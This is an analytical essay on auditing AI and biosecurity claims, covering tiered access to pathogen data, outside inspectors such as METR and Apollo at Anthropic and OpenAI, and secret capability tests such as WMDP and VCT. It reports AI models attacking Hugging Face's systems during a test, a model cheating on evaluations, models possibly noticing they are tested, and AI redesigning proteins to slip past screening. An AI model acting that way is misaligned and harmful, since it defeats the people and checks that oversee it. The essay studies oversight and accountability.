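An independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the classification rules. Researchers would classify their own data before collecting them, and a local or regional committee would review the decision within a guaranteed time. The board itself would review the most worrying types of experiment. Researchers could appeal to an independent body, and the rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants.

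Bloomfield and colleagues designed these protections in response to problems at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research. NIH committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or meant to block disfavoured lines of study, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Audits could easily be disfavoured too, so the right of appeal may matter more to auditors than any of the technical safeguards.

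The main objection is that it isn't feasible to identify in advance which data to exclude to prevent risky predictions without losing useful ones. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) makes this argument. A model may use the same data to predict that a virus is dangerous and that a vaccine is safe. The remaining option is to exclude large amounts of data, which, according to the report, is more likely to hinder research.

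This objection is stronger against removing data than against vetting the people who use them, because approved researchers could still train on everything. But it shows how hard the data would be to classify. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US policy as too vague because it relies on scientists to judge whether an experiment can be "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. Their own definitions for levels 1 to 4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something. They expect the board to replace this wording with precise lists of virus families, data types and quantities, but until it does, their scheme is vague in the same way.

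BDL-1 is also broader than references to a narrow set of data suggest. Taken literally, it covers every new genome of a virus that infects tomato plants. Someone would have to run the controls at that level, even though they are light.

Support for the scheme itself is also less broad than some coverage implies. Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed it, but according to Bloomfield and colleagues, they endorsed data controls in general, at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

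### Managed release through IBBIS

One real example of vetted access is for the data behind a single study. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything dangerous. In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft and several other organisations reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign hazardous proteins so that this software missed them. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the researchers worked on the problem in confidence, as security researchers do with an unpatched flaw, and delayed publication until companies had widely adopted improved software.

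The improvements reduced the danger of publishing, but the researchers still thought that some of the data and code could help an attacker. They consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations. Some wanted everything published so that others could reproduce the work, and some urged restraint. The researchers published the paper and gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva.

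A researcher who wants the material tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. An expert biosecurity committee then decides whether to grant access. Microsoft describes "several tiers" of material, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Approved users sign an agreement that is suited to what they receive and includes a promise not to disclose it.

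Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment meant to fund the programme permanently. If IBBIS has to close, another trusted organisation is to take over. The material can become public once the risk has passed. The owners in earlier sections who deleted a dataset, or left it on a web page until they lost interest, made no comparable arrangements. The scheme has also taken on new material from a follow-up study. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler et al., 2026) directs readers to IBBIS for its supplementary data.

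There appear to be no public figures on how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has admitted or how long they waited, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee grants most requests, refuses most or handles few at all. Publishing yearly figures on requests, refusals and waiting times would reveal nothing dangerous.

IBBIS is not a neutral gatekeeper either. Its staff member Tessa Alexanian co-authored both studies, and Microsoft, whose researchers led them, funded the endowment. Anyone who doubts the results must request the evidence from an organisation that helped produce them. Nothing suggests that IBBIS has refused anyone access for this reason, but an outside appeal body would make the arrangement easier to trust.

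Researchers can investigate part of the hazard without any restricted data. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used harmless proteins as stand-ins for hazardous ones and found that current AI tools could not yet reliably redesign a protein so that it both kept working and escaped screening. This suggests that the immediate danger was smaller than the computer results alone implied. The team included Microsoft researchers, so the study was not an independent check, but the team offered its test proteins as a benchmark for other laboratories.

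### NTI's framework for biological AI tools

The data levels control what people can train a model on, while NTI's proposal controls who can use the finished model. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts models into four levels of risk. A program that predicts whether two proteins will interact might be at level 1. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and new laboratory results on what different variants do would be at level 4.

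Users can either get the full model, including its weights, or send requests through an API to a model that stays on the developer's computers. The rules for API access are looser because the developer can watch for misuse and keep the model's safeguards in place.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
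| 3, medium | Those with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Those with a specific project that requires it | Those with a reason to use it |

The checks become stricter in the same way. An institutional email address and a plausible affiliation may be enough to count as a legitimate user. Someone who needs to show a reason for access might join a video call, show identification and point to published work. For a specific project, the developer might ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans. DNA companies go further for their riskiest orders, often asking for a signature from the customer's biosafety officer.

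For an auditor, API access is black-box access and access to the full model is white-box access. Auditing a level 4 model properly would therefore require a documented project backed by an institution. A university team could meet that requirement, but a freelance investigator probably couldn't.

Carter and Butchello count peer review and reproducibility as legitimate reasons for access, and ask developers to accept them "whenever possible". But the developer, or the platform hosting the model, decides who gets access, and their framework does not include the appeals that Bloomfield and colleagues want. A developer who dislikes a critic could deny access by calling the critic's project plan unconvincing.

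Running the checks also costs money. Carter and Butchello interviewed an unnamed organisation whose description closely matches IBBIS, and it expected to spend staff time on every applicant and to pay for legal advice on its agreements and on export controls. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, adds that university promotion committees have only recently learned to reward open software and are unlikely to give credit for a restricted release. Academic laboratories develop many of these models, so a framework that relies on their goodwill may not succeed without funding.

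### Delay in an outbreak

Vetting does the most harm when a new disease is spreading and researchers need data immediately. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), the version of the proposal published in *Science*, suggests that expert panels could grant these exceptions.

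*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), also from the University of Virginia, tests this against the events of early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it enters human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using such findings to choose vaccine candidates. The World Health Organization did not call the outbreak a pandemic until March. Much of that laboratory work would probably have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4, so a panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the disease was.

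Even an ordinary review could have taken too long. Biohub, a research organisation that hosts biological models, says in *Request for Research Access* that approval to work with restricted keywords or sequences may take up to 30 days. With that timeline, a researcher who applied on the day the genome appeared might have waited until 9 February.

Governments could reduce the delay by making the exception automatic, for example when a health agency reports sustained spread between people. The panel could later reimpose controls on data not yet released. Governments could also approve laboratories in advance. The NIH's *All of Us* programme, which holds health and genetic data on American volunteers, vets users once, then lets them start new studies without another review. According to the National Academies, 1,038 institutions had signed the programme's agreement by December 2024.

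An outbreak exception would make laboratory results on a pandemic virus permanently public, even though the top levels exist to protect exactly this kind of data. Supporters of the scheme have to accept this to get a fast response.

### Unequal access between countries

Vetting favours people who look like established scientists. Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that relying on common signs of legitimacy, such as a well-known employer or a list of publications, disadvantages researchers at newer and poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South. Several asked for flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to review applications instead of leaving the decision to automated checks.

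A platform run by the US government might put off foreign users. According to the National Academies, NIH's genetic data committee consisted entirely of federal employees, although requests came from all over the world. Some scientists may also hesitate to identify themselves to any gatekeeper if they fear that their research could lead to lost funding or intimidation.

In the H5N1 dispute, countries where the virus was circulating had supplied samples to international researchers and expected to benefit from the results. Withholding the details from their scientists would have given those countries a reason to stop sharing. An auditor from such a country might also be the most motivated to check whether a claimed danger is real.

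API access can be fairer in one respect, because users don't need expensive computers or much technical skill. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans to give researchers, health officials and manufacturers around the world access tiered by risk. But access would still depend on who passes the checks. International agreement would also help, since Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their scheme can't last unless every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

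### Publishing a failed replication

Vetted access supports an independent audit only if approved users can report that the original result was wrong. Microsoft says its arrangement with IBBIS allows others to replicate and extend the work, but every approved user must accept non-disclosure terms. Its public account doesn't specify whether a user may publish a failed replication, or who decides which details the user must leave out. A careful scientist would want those terms in writing before committing a year to the work.

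The secure environments in the BDL scheme raise a similar problem. Staff would check everything that leaves and could limit it to statistics and harmless summaries. An auditor should easily get approval to report that a result did not reproduce, but might not get approval to release the evidence. The original authors could then dismiss the finding as unsupported.

The restrictions can also make it hard for the owner to publish. One US national laboratory told Carter and Butchello that few journals would accept results from its restricted model of how epidemics spread. Journals ask for open data because readers need the data to catch mistakes. The National Academies suggest that NIH's push for data sharing was partly a response to published results that nobody could reproduce.

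The access agreement could settle most of this in advance. It could guarantee that users may publish their conclusions, favourable or not, and let the custodian remove only hazardous details. The user could add a redaction statement telling readers whether the custodian removed anything important to the conclusions. The custodian could keep the full analysis for the original authors and other approved researchers to examine and debate.

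A public list of approved projects would help too. *All of Us* requires a public description of every study that uses its data, and some secure environments publish a log of every analysis. Outsiders could use such a list to spot replications that began but whose results were never reported, and ask what happened to them.

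## The case for appointed inspectors: unreleased models and company records

Some models and company records are so sensitive that their owners won't share them even with vetted researchers. An owner can instead appoint a few trusted outsiders as inspectors, who see the material and report to everyone else. Inspectors check whether the owner's claims are true, unlike vetted users of pathogen data, who usually want it for research.

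Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything that bears on safety. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and relies on them to publish their conclusions and whatever evidence they can.

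### Models that stay inside the company

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders can use the ledger of flaws discussed earlier to check some of what Anthropic's models found, but not what else Mythos Preview could do.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI models, tested a pre-release version of a new Anthropic model. According to *METR*, an online reference page about the organisation, the model found four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning task, while Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, found two. METR also noted that the new model judged ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. Readers could learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses without it being released.

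Some newer models may never be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

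These sources are anonymous and outsiders can't test the models, so the public can't judge whether the fears are justified. Withholding a model doesn't remove the danger. An unreleased OpenAI model led an attack on another company in July, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing finished models would not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't see. It therefore recommends embedded evaluators, outside auditors who work inside a company with access close to that of its staff. Apollo was preparing to become one when it wrote this, so it had an interest in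 the conclusion.

### Redaction statements in METR's reviews

Inspectors who see confidential evidence usually have to leave some of it out of their published report. In its risk reports, Anthropic assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. METR's reviews of these reports show how much readers can learn from a redaction statement about the material left out.

Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted drafts of an early report, which METR (2025) reviewed in October. METR again read the full text for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, and discussed the cuts Anthropic had made for the public version.

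METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from that model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR's main doubt was that the model might have noticed it was being tested, which would weaken the results. METR also said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Inspectors of an unreleased model won't have that reassurance.

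Another review covered Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the reviewers had seen a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version. Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen of their questions.

METR accepted the conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence was too weak to establish it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR published its original review alongside an updated one that covered Anthropic's planned corrections, and recommended that people read the original. Readers could therefore see what had been wrong with the report even if Anthropic corrected it.

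METR's review of the August report is the best example of what readers gain from an inspector. In the public version, Anthropic said that using AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

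METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's public wording, "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but readers of the public version could not have known how close the number was to two.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The reviewers said they had described every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. Anthropic could have redacted any non-public information from the review, but evidently chose to leave this criticism in.

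### When the inspector can't show the evidence

On 5 November, the day it published that review, METR also released a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for about eleven weeks on the study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it was given free use of Anthropic's models.

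METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent.

The redaction statement was much less reassuring than the earlier ones. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was free to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

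Readers can assess part of the case from the unredacted material. METR's analysis of benchmark scores gives an acceleration of 1.9 times, but other reasonable methods give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers would need the redacted material to decide how far to trust the "about twice" figure. METR says that much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so another inspector might have read it differently.

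A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* and declined to provide the unredacted report. White said the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers, but conceded, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

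Anthropic's reason for withholding the information is partly commercial and partly about safety, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on AI companies to slow down. This is a better reason for keeping the information from competitors than from a parliamentary committee, although a committee could leak it.

A second inspector with the same access could check METR's interpretation without publishing anything confidential. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

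### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to investigate the models' behaviour. The inspectors' job was harder than in the reviews of Anthropic's reports because they had to reconstruct events themselves. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

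Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They agreed with the company to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did OpenAI give them?
- What did the models do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal it?
- Did they work together?
- Did the design of the test contribute to their behaviour?

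OpenAI asked for the last question. It was a fair one, but the answer could also shift some of the blame to the test.

The day before the agreement, METR published an account of what a thorough outside investigation should cover. The agreed list omitted three of its topics: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the models would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, how far the attackers had got into its systems, or its plans to prevent another incident.

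OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. Those dates excluded related behaviour that had begun during training in May and a further compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

During their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set might be incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, selected with a simpler search. This brought the total to about 1,300. If OpenAI had kept to its original plan of a single two-day visit, the investigators would have seen only about a fifth of these transcripts, selected by the company under investigation.

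The larger set also let the investigators check for gaps. They drew 100 random messages that the models had sent one another and looked for the transcript each came from. They concluded that their transcripts covered the models responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. This is a strong check, but OpenAI had also supplied the messages. The investigators also relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts, though they saw no sign that it had.

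OpenAI had withdrawn the unreleased model that was mainly responsible for the attack. It told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators couldn't run the model to test their explanations of its behaviour. They also had only OpenAI's word that the withdrawal was complete.

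Three people couldn't read all the transcripts in six days, because many were millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and spent about $400,000 of free credits on it. In *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported their warning that relying on the model could weaken the investigation. The model made errors they didn't notice for some time, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that they could only spot-check.

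GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and Greenblatt (2026) put its share of the activity at roughly 5 per cent. Repeating some of the analysis with another company's model would have been better, if OpenAI could have arranged this securely.

OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it could redact any non-public information from their report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase. They said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

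The outside report still gave the public a good deal of information that OpenAI's own did not. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omitted the specific prompt it had given the models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that he "came away disappointed" from OpenAI's account but found the outside report far more revealing. METR itself said the exercise set "an excellent precedent".

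### The need to be invited back

In a footnote, the investigators explained that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their claims and conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback.

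The admission is unusually candid, but readers can't tell which judgments were affected or how much. The investigators had a reasonable argument for restraint, because if a harsh report persuades companies to stop inviting inspectors, the public may learn nothing about the next incident. But every inspector who depends on invitations has the same incentive to hold back, so their published reports will probably be somewhat less critical of companies than their private views.

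METR had faced the same problem in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside the four companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw from the pilot without the public finding out. METR offered this option partly because it wanted to stay on good terms with the companies.

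METR was also fairly selective about which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. In the report's redaction statement, METR said that the companies had removed nothing else important, but it acknowledged that they had cut some interesting supporting details. Even a statement that nothing important was removed therefore depends on the inspector's judgment of what counts as important.

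A reader of the report commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This may change if the public comes to distrust companies that refuse inspection, or if laws require companies to accept it.

### Newer agreements

METR worked under tighter control when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It used the model through an API, signed a standard confidentiality agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its post. METR's informal understanding was that these teams would check only for confidential information, and it says it changed no conclusions or tone because of the review. It published unwelcome findings, including that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions based on non-public information, so METR warned that the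 evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability".

In October Anthropic announced much broader terms for six METR staff. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. A Ukrainian news article, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives further details from the announcement. Anthropic encourages its employees to speak to the METR staff as they would to colleagues. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

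METR's November assessment appeared three weeks after the announcement but still used the older terms, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information. This may be because the work had begun in August. The narrower redaction rules will be easier to judge once METR publishes a report under them.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses their internal workings). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe agreements that differ considerably from METR's arrangement with Anthropic.

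| Arrangement | Access | Company's control over publication | What inspectors may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company equipment and internal tools | Redactions in narrow categories; no veto | Their opinion of the redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with access limited to agreed questions | Redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How the conditions and redactions limited their work |
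| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Redaction requests; no publication of results on internal-only models | Access refused, and whether restrictions affected conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. The public can test a released model, so inspectors are most useful when a model stays inside the company. Transluce will test at least one internal-only model but can publish only its findings about released models. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on a warning but is part of the organisation under inspection.

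Transluce acknowledges that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on every request for more access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because OpenAI had set it up voluntarily, but argued that it fell short of Altman's promise.

METR appears to have more freedom than Transluce in its work at OpenAI. It will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error), and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will mainly support OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

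### Conversations with employees

Documents and transcripts may not reveal a problem that employees already know about. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said interviews with staff "help you find your blind spots." In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she complained that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She added that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system.

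Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The restriction should prevent Apollo from publishing an employee's honest mistake. But it may also exclude evidence that is hard to confirm any other way, such as several employees saying that managers discourage them from raising problems.

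These rules came a month after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In October 2026 the Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

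The three researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him it objected to how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders don't have the evidence to decide between these accounts. A company can reasonably discipline employees who mishandle confidential information, even if they gave it to a trusted evaluator. But staff who watched the dispute may now be more cautious with inspectors, whichever side is right. A list of employees approved to talk to inspectors could reassure the people on it, but anyone else with something awkward to report would have to involve the company first.

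### Independence from the company

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to placing government examiners inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too small and has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Gyges concludes that "METR is not capable of being a meaningful check on Anthropic."

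Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. But METR has still been a limited check. It published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, criticised the company's survey and disclosed that most of the key evidence was missing from its November assessment. None of this forced Anthropic to act, but it gave the public grounds to question the company's claims.

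Personal ties are a separate problem. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from inspecting Anthropic under the standards that apply to accountants.

METR depends less on the companies for money. It doesn't accept payment for these assessments, and it reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which can be worth a great deal. The credits from OpenAI, for example, were worth $400,000.

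Other inspectors may have closer business ties. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic has also appointed Accenture, a consulting company that helps businesses adopt AI. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Yet under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company it evaluates. A joint programme on this scale could make it harder for Accenture to publish a damaging finding, though Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled way to fund such work.

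Inspectors must also keep the material safe. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. A company can reduce this risk by having inspectors work on its own equipment, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do, but they then need its cooperation even to open their own notes.

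## Can a result be checked when the dangerous-capability test is secret?

Companies and inspectors often support their claims about a model with scores from dangerous-capability evaluations that the public can't read. Testers keep the questions secret because publishing them may reveal hazardous knowledge or let them leak into training data, and a model that has memorised the answers looks more capable than it is. A developer could also train a model to fail the published questions, which would make it look safer than it is.

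But a secret test leaves readers with a score they can't interpret. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, also complained that private testing holds back research on how to measure and reduce misuse. Testers have tried several compromises:

| Test | Who holds the questions | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, on biology, chemistry and hacking | Everyone | Every question and answer, and the score of any model they can run |
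| Virology Capabilities Test | Its creators and those they share it with | The published method and the scores of human experts |
| Other tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | SecureBio | Descriptions, scores and comparisons with experts |
| Companies' in-house tests | The company | Whatever the company chooses to report |
| The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests | The institute | Scores and general descriptions |
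| Nuclear tests of Anthropic's models | The US nuclear agency | Almost nothing |

### WMDP, a public substitute for hazardous questions

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions that cost more than $200,000 to write. Li and colleagues could publish it because the questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material, such as an earlier step or a neighbouring topic, but not the dangerous material itself. The team dropped questions that specialists flagged as too sensitive. Two more specialists then judged each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the set against export controls.

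The team removed 122 sensitive biology questions from the public set and kept them private. Two open-weight models did about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after the team used a technique to remove hazardous knowledge from the models. This is good evidence that harmless questions can stand in for hazardous ones, although it comes from only two models, both weak by current standards. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because they don't have the private questions.

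Publishing WMDP let other people find its faults. While using its biology questions, O'Brien and colleagues found that the longest answer was often correct. If the questions had been secret, only the people who held them could have noticed. Readers also need to know which version a developer used. Li and colleagues' early version had 4,157 questions, but the three parts listed in *ICCU* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, add up to 3,668.

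Ho and Berg (2025) described WMDP as largely saturated in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI. Leading models already score about as high as the test allows, so it can no longer distinguish between them. A model with a low score probably can't give much help with a weapon, because it lacks the knowledge tested. But a high score doesn't establish that a model can help, since, as Li and colleagues warned from the start, it might know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan.

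### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about why laboratory experiments went wrong and how to fix them. Its creators, at SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, left out overtly hazardous material. They published their method and results but restrict access to the questions.

The most useful thing they published is an expert baseline, the score that human specialists get on the same test. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own areas of expertise. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from mid-2026, OpenAI's model scored about 54 per cent. That is more than twice the experts' average and higher than any expert's score, but without the baseline a reader might think it mediocre.

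Small changes to a test can hide a real difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes an example involving VCT. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from several options. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59 per cent, so o3 appeared to be no better at virology. When SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended format, in which a model must identify every correct answer, o1 scored 35 per cent and o3 scored 44 per cent.

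OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so this was not concealment. But a reader of OpenAI's report could not discover the improvement, while SecureBio could because it had the questions and could run both models itself.

Margins of error can also mislead. SecureBio gave a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 a score of 52.0 per cent, plus or minus 0.3. That margin is so small that it must describe only how much the score varied when the model took the same test repeatedly. With 322 questions, the uncertainty about how the model would do on a different set of virology questions could be more than five percentage points either way.

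### Tests that only the tester can read

SecureBio has built three more tests that it does not publish. They cover general molecular biology, human pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse, and knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. In its *2025 in Review*, SecureBio says the tests are meant to capture abilities that matter for real misuse, "not just textbook knowledge".

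An outsider can learn a fair amount from the published results. SecureBio reports how often each model refused to answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of the pathogen questions, so its high score on the rest is weak evidence of how it would do on the whole test. SecureBio also reports that the experts often answered only some of the questions. GPT-5.5 beat every expert on the rare-knowledge test except one, who had answered just two questions.

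But outside readers cannot resolve some discrepancies. SecureBio reported that the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 per cent on the rare-knowledge test. It later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68 per cent, about nine points more than GPT-5.5, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59. OpenAI may have improved the model before release, or SecureBio may have treated refusals differently. Readers would need SecureBio's records to find out why the figures differ.

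SecureBio takes several precautions against leaks and cheating, which SecureBio sets out in its principles for assessing models:

- It bars companies from training on its tests and does not give them the answers to its private questions.
- It reports overall scores, so a company can't work out which questions to practise.
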